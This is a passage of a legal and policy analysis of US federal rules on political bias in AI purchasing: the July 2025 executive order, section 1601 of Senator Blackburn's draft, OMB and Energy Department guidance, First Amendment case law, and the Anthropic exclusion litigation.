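| | July 2025 order | Section 1601 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Seven, covering much the same ground |
| DEI | Named as a dogma, with an explanation and examples | Named as a dogma, with no explanation |
| Intentional political judgments | Allowed if the user asks for them or can readily find them | Ruled out only in outputs that are "not prompted or otherwise readily available" |
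| Effect of disclosure | Satisfies the duty to be transparent about political judgments | Can show that a model meets all four political principles |
| Government Accountability Office | Not covered | Covered |

The change to the third row looks like a drafting mistake. The order's exception depends on whether the user can find out about the political judgment, while section 1601's depends on whether the output itself is prompted or available. Almost everything a chatbot writes answers a prompt, and the user can read it, so the literal text would forbid almost nothing. A court might well follow the order's meaning instead, since Blackburn presents the section as codifying the order.

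The change in the effect of disclosure could matter more. Under section 1601, OMB must let vendors show compliance with the political principles "by being transparent about ideological judgments", which they could do by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Read literally, this would let a vendor build a model with a strong political lean, disclose the instructions behind it and qualify as neutral. An agency could still buy a different model, because the section does not require it to buy every model that qualifies.

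The order is much more specific about DEI. It defines DEI in AI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how outputs represent race or sex, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for images. In another example, a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced such images for people of other races. Both examples concern images, although the order's binding rule covers only language models.

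Section 1601 covers the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The section cites the whole legal definition of an independent establishment, and the second paragraph of that definition names the office. The order cites only the first paragraph.

### What the budget office told agencies to do

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the July order. It repeats both of the order's principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

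For every purchase of a language model, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- its policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the wider system or the data, often called a "card"
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies may ask for more information when the planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model. They can request system prompts, descriptions of content filters and the results of political bias tests, such as paired-prompt tests. They can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with a state or foreign law. OMB advises them to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

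Many agencies buy models through resellers or as part of other software, and a reseller may know little about how the developer trained the model. OMB tells agencies to take this into account. It also accepts that neutrality matters less for some uses, such as summarising cybersecurity incidents.

The guidance sets no test or pass mark, so a vendor can choose an evaluation that makes its model look good. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

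Agencies had to put the principles into any solicitation or order for a language model issued after 11 December 2025. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which had to include a process for staff to report biased outputs. Where practicable, they should amend existing contracts before using an option to extend them.

OMB also wants contracts to describe the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. That wording makes it easier to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It could also expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly makes a material false statement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. Promising perfect neutrality would therefore be risky for a vendor.

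National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. Free open-source models are also exempt from the formal requirements, but agencies should examine them before use. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how one agency turned the guidance into contract terms. The department issued this letter to its contracting officers on 8 May, two months after OMB's deadline.

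The draft bill's contract clause is stricter than the order. By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This covers unintended bias, whereas the order mainly concerns manipulation and deliberate judgments. A model may take a side when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

Contractors must test their systems for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check compliance again every year. If the department finds material bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense. The department can withhold payment or end the contract if the contractor doesn't fix the bias in time. Subcontractors must accept similar terms.

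This audit is in some respects better than the one in section 801, because it specifies a testing method and requires a remedy. But contractors test their own systems, while section 801 requires an outside auditor. The clause also doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which private organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says applying the policy to research is complicated and promises further guidance.

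The clause doesn't mention DEI. It also omits the term on decommissioning costs that the July order requires agencies to include in new contracts for language models. OMB's guidance omits that term too, perhaps because vendors objected to an open-ended cost or because officials left it to be settled contract by contract.

OpenAI and Anthropic could already offer agencies their own published bias tests. The government's exclusion of Anthropic's Claude in 2026, the best-known attempt to remove a model from federal use, relied on laws about supply chain security risks, not on the unbiased AI principles.

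### What a statute would add

A future president could revoke the July order on the first day in office, as Trump did with President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. Only Congress could repeal section 1601. The section also has no expiry date, whereas OMB's guidance will lapse in 2027 if nobody renews it.

A statute would also make the rule harder to challenge in court. Presidents have broad authority over federal purchasing, but courts sometimes find that they have exceeded it. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that Biden had probably done so when he required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. A vendor could make a similar argument against the July order, but not against a rule that Congress had passed.

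A later president would still have considerable control over how the rule worked. OMB would write the guidance and could make it very lenient. It could also identify other beliefs as dogmas, because the words "such as" make DEI only an example. A Democratic administration might decide that a model trained to dismiss climate science reflected an ideological dogma. If agencies neglected the rule, nobody could use section 1601 to make them enforce it.

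### A hidden instruction about diversity

Suppose a vendor offers an agency a writing assistant for its personnel office. The system prompt, which users can't see, instructs the model to mention diversity goals in every job advertisement. An employee asks for an advertisement for an accountant, and the draft includes a sentence about building a diverse workforce.

Under the July order, the vendor has deliberately added a political judgment that the employee did not request and cannot readily discover. The vendor could delete the instruction or display it beside the chat window, which would make the judgment accessible to the employee. Telling only the agency's contracting officer wouldn't be enough, because the employee is the end user. Even a visible instruction might violate the separate ban on manipulating responses in favour of DEI.

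Section 1601 might let the vendor keep the instruction if it disclosed the system prompt to the agency, because a vendor can show compliance with all four political principles through disclosure. OMB might close this loophole through guidance, and the agency could choose another product either way.

The agency might not discover the instruction under the existing guidance, because system prompts are not among the four things it must request and a summary of the model does not have to reproduce them. An employee who noticed the same sentence in every advertisement could report it, and the agency could then ask for the prompt.

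Under the Energy Department's clause, if the department considered the instruction a promotion of an ideology, the vendor would have to remove it from the default settings, not just disclose it. An employee could still ask for a sentence about diversity. The vendor could edit a system prompt in minutes, but if the behavior came from the guidelines for people who rated the model's answers, the vendor might have to train the model further.

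The result would also change if the advertisement were false, for example by describing a diversity target that the agency had abolished. Disclosure under section 1601 helps only with the political principles, so the vendor would still have to correct the error. An instruction to criticise diversity programmes in every advertisement would raise the same neutrality problem as the original instruction, although the draft doesn't list opposition to DEI as an example of dogma.

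### Can the government choose a model for its politics?

The First Amendment restricts the government less as a buyer or funder than as a regulator. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar family planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion in projects it funded. The clinics could still offer such counselling separately, with other money.

In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. It reasoned that vague criteria are less of a problem when the government decides what to fund than when it punishes people. This reasoning would help the government defend undefined terms such as "ideological neutrality". The Court also warned that using grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints would be a different case.

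These precedents probably protect the basic purchasing rule. When a chatbot on an agency's website answers the public, the government is arguably speaking for itself and may choose its own message. An agency that asks for a neutral tool to summarise reports still leaves the vendor free to sell an opinionated one to other customers.

However, the government may not offer a benefit or contract on terms that improperly restrict the recipient's rights, which is known as an unconstitutional condition. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups have a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV and AIDS. The Court did so because the requirement controlled what the groups said outside the funded work.

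Contractors also have protection against retaliation. In *Umbehr*, a rubbish haulier lost his county contract after criticising the county commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment covers contractors like him, but that courts must weigh their rights against the government's interests as a customer.

### One model for public and private customers

Developers often sell versions of the same model to agencies, companies and the public. Section 1601 doesn't expressly regulate the versions sold to companies and the public. But an agency could buy only a model "developed in accordance with" the principles, and much of a model's development happens before the developer adapts it for particular customers.

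A developer could often comply by giving the government version its own system prompt or some additional training, which would be far cheaper than training a separate model from scratch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one existing government version, Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers that has fewer restrictions on use than the commercial product.

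If OMB accepted a neutral government version, the rule would resemble the one in *Rust*, because the developer could still express other views in its commercial products. If an agency rejected that version because the company's public chatbot promoted DEI, the case would look much more like *Alliance for Open Society*, because the agency would be using a contract to influence speech it wasn't buying.

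A small developer might be able to afford only one model and decide to make it neutral for everyone. This would affect what private users read, but large customers often influence products. The government would probably win if its rule left the company free to sell a separate version. A challenger would have a stronger case if OMB required changes to the shared training that couldn't be made by adjusting the model later.

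The July order contains evidence for both sides. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace, which suggests a limited purpose. But it begins by describing how "Americans of all ages" will use AI to learn, a concern that extends well beyond federal offices. A challenger would also have to persuade a court that a model's outputs are the developer's speech, an unsettled question.

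### The exclusion of Anthropic

The most important recent test of how far the government can go in acting against an AI vendor is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not whether Claude's answers were politically biased.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department wanted a contract allowing all lawful uses, which Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day, Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that military contractors could not do business with it.

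Two courts reviewed the government's actions under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising the government's position, and held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. Anthropic had submitted evidence that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

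Lin refused to apply the balancing test from *Umbehr*, which applies when the government acts as a customer, for example by ending a contract. She viewed a permanent ban across all agencies, together with a boycott by military contractors, as a use of the government's power to regulate and punish. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient *Umbehr* test. But she accepted that the department could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another AI vendor.

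The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September in a case about a 2018 law on supply chain security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's exclusion. The majority agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

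Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The exclusion under the 2018 law is still in place, even though Lin set aside the separate designation in California.

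#### What the rulings mean for the purchasing rule

Both decisions suggest that an agency could usually decline to buy a model whose vendor refused a neutrality clause. Lin accepted that the government is free to choose its vendors, and the D.C. Circuit distinguished refusing contract terms from protected advocacy.

However, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning doesn't fully answer a challenge to section 1601. The terms Anthropic refused concerned what the military could do with Claude, while a neutrality clause concerns what a model writes. A vendor could argue that the clause is an unconstitutional condition. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) made a similar argument for Anthropic, relying on *Alliance for Open Society*. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) notes that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are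 themselves protected speech.

Courts may also defer less to the government when it buys a writing assistant for a civilian agency. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. An agency couldn't give that reason for rejecting a chatbot for its personnel office.

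Lin's ruling would help a vendor most if officials used section 1601 as a punishment. An agency can reject a model after finding that it gives slanted answers. But if the President banned a company from all federal work because its chief executive had criticised him, a neutrality clause would be a poor defence of the ban. Public attacks on the company as "woke" could be evidence of retaliation, as they were in California.

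Vendors might accept doubtful terms to avoid a dispute. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A vendor negotiating over a neutrality clause might have a similar fear, even though the only penalties in section 1601 itself are the loss of a contract and the cost of removing the model.

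### Is a rule that names DEI neutral?

Section 1601 requires neutrality but names only one set of contested ideas, DEI, as an "ideological dogma". If Congress imposed the same rule on private chatbots, a court would very probably call it viewpoint discrimination, because DEI is a disputed public issue and the text disparages only the supporters' side.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the July order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". One reason for concern is that the order treats the use of concepts such as systemic racism as a form of DEI. If OMB interpreted section 1601 the same way, a vendor might train its model to avoid these concepts even when a truthful answer required them. A user who asked for a summary of research on hiring discrimination could then get an incomplete answer.

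Supporters can reply that DEI is only an example and that the rule forbids every ideological dogma. They can also point to the pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Those pictures are inaccurate whatever the user's politics, and an agency has good reason not to pay for them. This is a good argument for requiring accuracy, but the first three principles in section 1601 already require it, so it isn't a reason to name DEI as well.

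The government's best legal defence is that it doesn't have to be neutral about what it buys. An administration that opposes DEI programmes can refuse to pay for software that promotes them, just as a later administration could refuse software that attacks them. *Rust* and *Finley* support this argument, as long as agencies judge only the product they are buying and not the vendor's other speech.

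That defence would probably protect ordinary purchasing decisions, but using it means accepting that the rule favours one viewpoint. It would be harder to use if an agency applied the DEI example to punish a vendor, because the wording would be evidence of hostility to a viewpoint. Congress could reduce this risk by deleting the example. OMB left it out of the guidance, and the Energy Department wrote a stricter neutrality clause without it.

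## Who supports and opposes the provisions, and how they fit other federal AI policy

Many groups support Blackburn's draft, but few have commented on its two provisions about political bias. On 22 April 2026 her office published *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), with statements from 23 supporters. Songwriters and record companies praised the copyright titles, parents praised the child safety titles, and several AI safety groups praised the bill's approach to testing or national security. None of the statements mentions the audit duty or the purchasing rule, though a few refer to censorship or bias in general terms.

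### Supporters

Mike Davis, who runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said the bill "pushes back on blue-state speech policing and bias mandates". He also credited it with carrying out Trump's policy of stopping state rules on "algorithmic discrimination" that, in his view, force AI to produce false outputs.

This describes Trump's policy better than it describes Blackburn's text. Nothing in the draft specifically cancels state rules on algorithmic discrimination, and section 801 would add a federal bias mandate. Davis could reply that an audit might show a state law had given a model a political slant, which would help anyone challenging that law. But section 801 doesn't require the auditor to look for the causes of any slant.

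The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, appears to be the only organisation to have defended the audits specifically. Its researchers Daniel Cochrane and Michael Toscano argue in *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* that technology companies have long manipulated public debate, mostly to liberals' advantage. They add that people now ask chatbots about voting and major life decisions, so hidden bias could threaten self-government.

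Their evidence comes from two groups critical of technology companies, the Media Research Center and America's Digital Shield, and concerns how Google and others use algorithms to influence elections. The chatbot tests published since 2024 are more relevant and support the complaint for most models, but Grok preferred Republicans in the midterm test.

A bigger problem is that the audits might not expose hidden bias to voters. Cochrane and Toscano write that the bill would make companies "disclose ideological biases in their models", but under section 801 the report goes only to the FTC. The FTC also might not classify chatbots as high-risk. Their argument supports a public audit of chatbots, which the draft doesn't clearly provide.

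They also say the public overwhelmingly favours the bill's provisions. The polls they cite found that voters oppose overriding state AI laws by 3 to 1 and put children's safety ahead of the industry's growth by 9 to 1. Neither question was about political bias.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wants federal standards that let Americans benefit from AI "without politically biased outputs" and opposes "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Section 801 also aims to prevent political bias in AI outputs, but the institute was setting out principles for a federal law, not endorsing Blackburn's audits.

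### Critics of the draft and of similar measures

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, rejected the whole draft without mentioning the audits. In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, she called it a "mood board" of old grievances against large technology companies. She wants rules that target particular problems instead of treating every company and use of AI alike.

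That principle counts against some of section 801, which gives a two-person start-up the same audit duty as Google. But the section does distinguish between uses, since it covers only systems that are high-risk because of where and how they are deployed. Supporters can also reply that a grievance may be justified, as Blackburn's complaint about Gemma was.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, also criticised the draft as a whole. In *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026), it calls the draft heavy-handed and at odds with the President's AI policy. The group wants a single national standard, so it objects to this draft, not to federal legislation in general. The White House published its own framework the day after that statement, and the group praised the part that opposes government pressure over content in *The Trump Administration's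 AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*.

No major civil liberties, libertarian or industry group appears to have addressed the audits directly. Some have criticised similar measures for reasons that would also apply to the audits.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded explanations from AI companies after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The free speech group FIRE objected that every developer would learn from such a letter that "just one politically sensitive answer" could lead to an investigation. FIRE also pointed out that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where he argued that federal officials violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19. A defender of section 801 could reasonably reply that a yearly audit of every high-risk system is fairer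 than an official reacting to one answer, though this would be more convincing if the draft required auditors to test more than a handful of answers.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a different concern about a House bill that would require safety audits. It argued that developers could narrow what their models say because of required disclosures, expensive compliance and auditors with an incentive to be aggressive. It wants such rules to be content-neutral, which would be difficult for an audit that has to compare how a model treats different opinions. But an audit might persuade a developer to stop refusing one side's requests, which would give users more speech, although the developer could instead refuse both sides.

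Critics of the purchasing rule have mostly focused on the July 2025 order it would write into law. Hardly anyone has discussed section 1601 itself.

### The December order on state AI laws

Blackburn says her draft would codify Trump's December order, *Executive Order 14365* (2025). In the order, Trump objects that state laws increasingly require companies "to embed ideological bias within models". He cites Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which he says may force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

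The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of burdensome state laws. The list must include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally make developers disclose or report information.

Section 801 wouldn't require developers to alter truthful outputs, but it could encourage them to. If an auditor counted a chatbot's caveats about climate science as slant, the developer could improve next year's result by deleting them. That would make the answers less accurate, which is the order's complaint about Colorado. The purchasing rule is less likely to have this effect because its first principle is truthfulness.

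The audit duty is harder to reconcile with the order's concern about reporting. If Colorado passed section 801 word for word, the required report on a chatbot's political viewpoints would be an obvious candidate for the Commerce Department's list, because the First Amendment case against that report is fairly strong.

The provisions do not legally conflict with the order, because the order targets only state laws. The administration could also say that a single federal audit avoids the patchwork of fifty different state regimes that the order criticises, and that looking for ideological bias serves the order's purpose. These arguments answer the objection about state regulation, but not the objection that government should not make developers report on their models' politics.

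### What the White House framework asks for

On 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations to Congress. The framework creates no legal obligations, as ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) points out.

The framework's section on free speech recommends that Congress stop the federal government from coercing technology companies, including AI companies, to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also recommends that Congress give Americans an effective way to seek redress when a federal agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or "dictate the information provided by an AI platform".

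The published framework doesn't include audits of political bias or any other check on whether a company's model is neutral. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) reported that the White House draft, like Blackburn's, would require third-party audits to prevent discrimination by political affiliation, but the article appeared on 19 March, the day before the framework came out, and may have relied on accounts of an unpublished version. PYMNTS also attributed the ban on "woke" AI in government to Trump's December order, but it comes from his July order.

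Cochrane and Toscano make a related mistake in writing that the White House reaffirmed a commitment to children, creators, conservatives and communities. The framework never mentions conservatives. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks's five Cs were child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Replacing "censorship" with "conservatives" changes the policy, since a rule against censorship protects speakers of every party.

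#### Does a bias audit fit the framework?

The framework introduces the two requests with the principle that the government must prevent "AI systems from being used to silence or censor lawful political expression". This helps Blackburn's case, because an audit could show whether a chatbot refuses to help one side. The framework also calls for Congress to use existing regulators, which include the FTC, instead of creating a new one.

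The two requests are meant to guard against the government, whereas section 801 is meant to guard against AI companies and puts a government agency in charge of the remedy. They are compatible in principle, because requiring an audit is not the same as ordering a company to change its answers. But an FTC official could use the threat of an investigation to pressure a company into changing them, which Congress is supposed to prevent under the framework. If Congress passed both, it would need to bar the FTC from using audit reports to apply such pressure, and Blackburn's draft contains no such rule.

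The purchasing rule is easier to reconcile with other federal AI policy, because an agency that declines to buy a model doesn't force the developer to change it for anyone else. But section 1601 names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, so a vendor that changed its model to keep a contract could plausibly say the rule served an ideological agenda.

Some comparisons of the two documents overlook these differences. Alston & Bird, for example, lists copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230 as the notable differences but omits the bias audit, which also belongs on the list.

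Blackburn's office said in April that the draft would address the framework's "six key objectives". The framework has seven parts, and her list leaves out the request for Congress to override burdensome state AI laws.

### What section 1701 leaves to the states

The draft's full title refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos", and Jones Walker reported in January that the plan would preempt, or override, certain state AI laws. The March bill text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office would preempt much less. Section 1701 provides that nothing in the Act preempts "any generally applicable law", including one "that may address artificial intelligence".

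A generally applicable law covers everybody, whether or not they use AI. For example, a state ban on racial discrimination in hiring applies equally to decisions made by a manager and by a computer program. It is less clear whether section 1701 also protects laws written only for AI. Fox Rothschild reads it as protecting state laws that address AI, contrary to what the December order had led people to expect. On a narrower reading, the section protects only general laws that happen to reach AI.

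The choice between these readings matters less than it seems, because section 1701 protects certain laws without overriding the ones it leaves out. Section 801 has no preemption clause either, so a court would apply the ordinary rule that a state law gives way if nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs the federal law's purpose. A state requirement to check a system for racial bias does not conflict in either way with a federal requirement to check it for political bias.

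Other titles have their own preemption clauses. Title VII, on product liability, overrides state law only where the two conflict. Latham & Watkins lists preemption of state law among the bill's broad implications, but the firm's detailed discussion correctly describes the bill's approach as more limited than the framework's.

The framework would go further by barring states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for what other people do with their models. It would keep general laws on fraud and consumer protection. Lowenstein Sandler listed Colorado's 2024 law, which covered high-risk systems in hiring and medicine, among the laws the framework might displace.

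Blackburn's caution about overriding state laws is consistent with her record. Roll Call noted that she had criticised proposals from Senator Ted Cruz and others to limit state regulation of AI without passing a federal law.

### One hiring tool, two audits

Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a much narrower one in May 2026, so the order's main example is out of date. Section 801 would leave the new law in place, along with Colorado's general ban on discrimination in employment. New York City's law on hiring tools is a clearer example of how state or local rules would overlap with the federal audit.

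If an employer in New York City uses a résumé screener, Local Law 144 already requires a yearly audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. If the FTC classed the screener as high-risk, section 801 would require a second yearly audit, for political bias. The vendor would probably have to arrange the second audit, and the report would go to the federal government. One auditor could do both, but would need different tests. The city audit can use records of real applicants, but few employers record applicants' politics, so the political audit would probably use invented résumés.

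Responding to one audit could also change the results of the other. If the racial audit showed that the screener selected too few Black applicants, the vendor might adjust the screener to select more. Black Americans vote heavily for Democrats, so the adjusted screener would probably select more Democrats too. An auditor who estimated real applicants' party affiliation and compared selection rates might then report a new bias against Republicans, but one who changed only the political club on otherwise identical résumés would not, because the adjustment had nothing to do with politics. Section 801 permits either method.

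The vendor could still obey both laws, since neither requires it to change the screener after an audit. But it would pay for two audits and might receive findings that seem to conflict. The December order was meant to spare companies such duplication.

### Later federal bills

The best-known later proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June 2026. It would not require audits for political bias. According to *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Trahan's office, its free speech section directs the Secretary of Commerce to study how the government pressures AI companies over content and to recommend ways for people to seek redress. The study provision follows the White House framework, but Cato called a study insufficient.

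The June draft requires outside audits only for catastrophic risk, and only for large developers of the most advanced models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these audits would happen twice a year. The auditors would need a federal licence, which they could lose for lacking independence or using obsolete methods, while Section 801 has neither safeguard.

| | Blackburn's draft (March) | White House framework (March) | Great American AI Act draft (June) |
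|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly, for political bias in high-risk systems | None requested | Twice a year, for catastrophic risk at large developers |
| Government pressure over content | No general rule | Congress should prohibit it and provide redress | A study |
| State AI laws | No general preemption | Override those that impose undue burdens | Override laws on AI development for three years |

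Civil rights groups had a different complaint about the June draft. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quotes Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who called "leaving civil rights behind" unacceptable because faulty AI could shut people out of jobs and housing. The same criticism would apply to section 801 of Blackburn's draft, which covers hiring systems but requires no check for racial bias. Unlike the June draft, however, Blackburn's leaves state protections in place.

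On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Its audits also concern the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By early December Trahan had put forward a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this version alongside two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The paper mentions no political bias audit in any of them. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

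Even the Institute for Family Studies, the main defender of the bias audits, hasn't treated them as essential. In September it signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that set out minimum requirements for a federal AI law, including binding safety standards, independent audits of advanced models and continued freedom for states to go further. The letter doesn't mention political bias. Left-leaning groups such as Public Citizen also signed, so the institute may have left out a demand they would have rejected.

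Two other bills address the framework's concern about government pressure. Senators Cruz and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act in June. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, has introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from her office, says the bill would let Americans take action when federal employees press AI companies to filter viewpoints or distort content. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports both bills because officials of both parties have tried to suppress speech they disliked.

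If Congress passed one of these bills together with section 801, a developer might have a defence against an FTC official who used an audit report to demand that its model give different answers. But so far, Congress has shown more interest in restraining officials than in auditing companies for political bias.

### State measures

No state appears to require audits of AI systems for political bias. Texas has a loosely related law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the sole intent of impairing a person's constitutional rights. The law would rarely apply to a politically biased chatbot, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, and few developers would have that sole intent.

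A state attorney general can act without a new law, as Bailey did in Missouri using his power over deceptive business practices. Section 801 wouldn't prevent this, so a developer could send the FTC a favourable audit report and still receive a demand from a state official who disliked one of its chatbot's answers.
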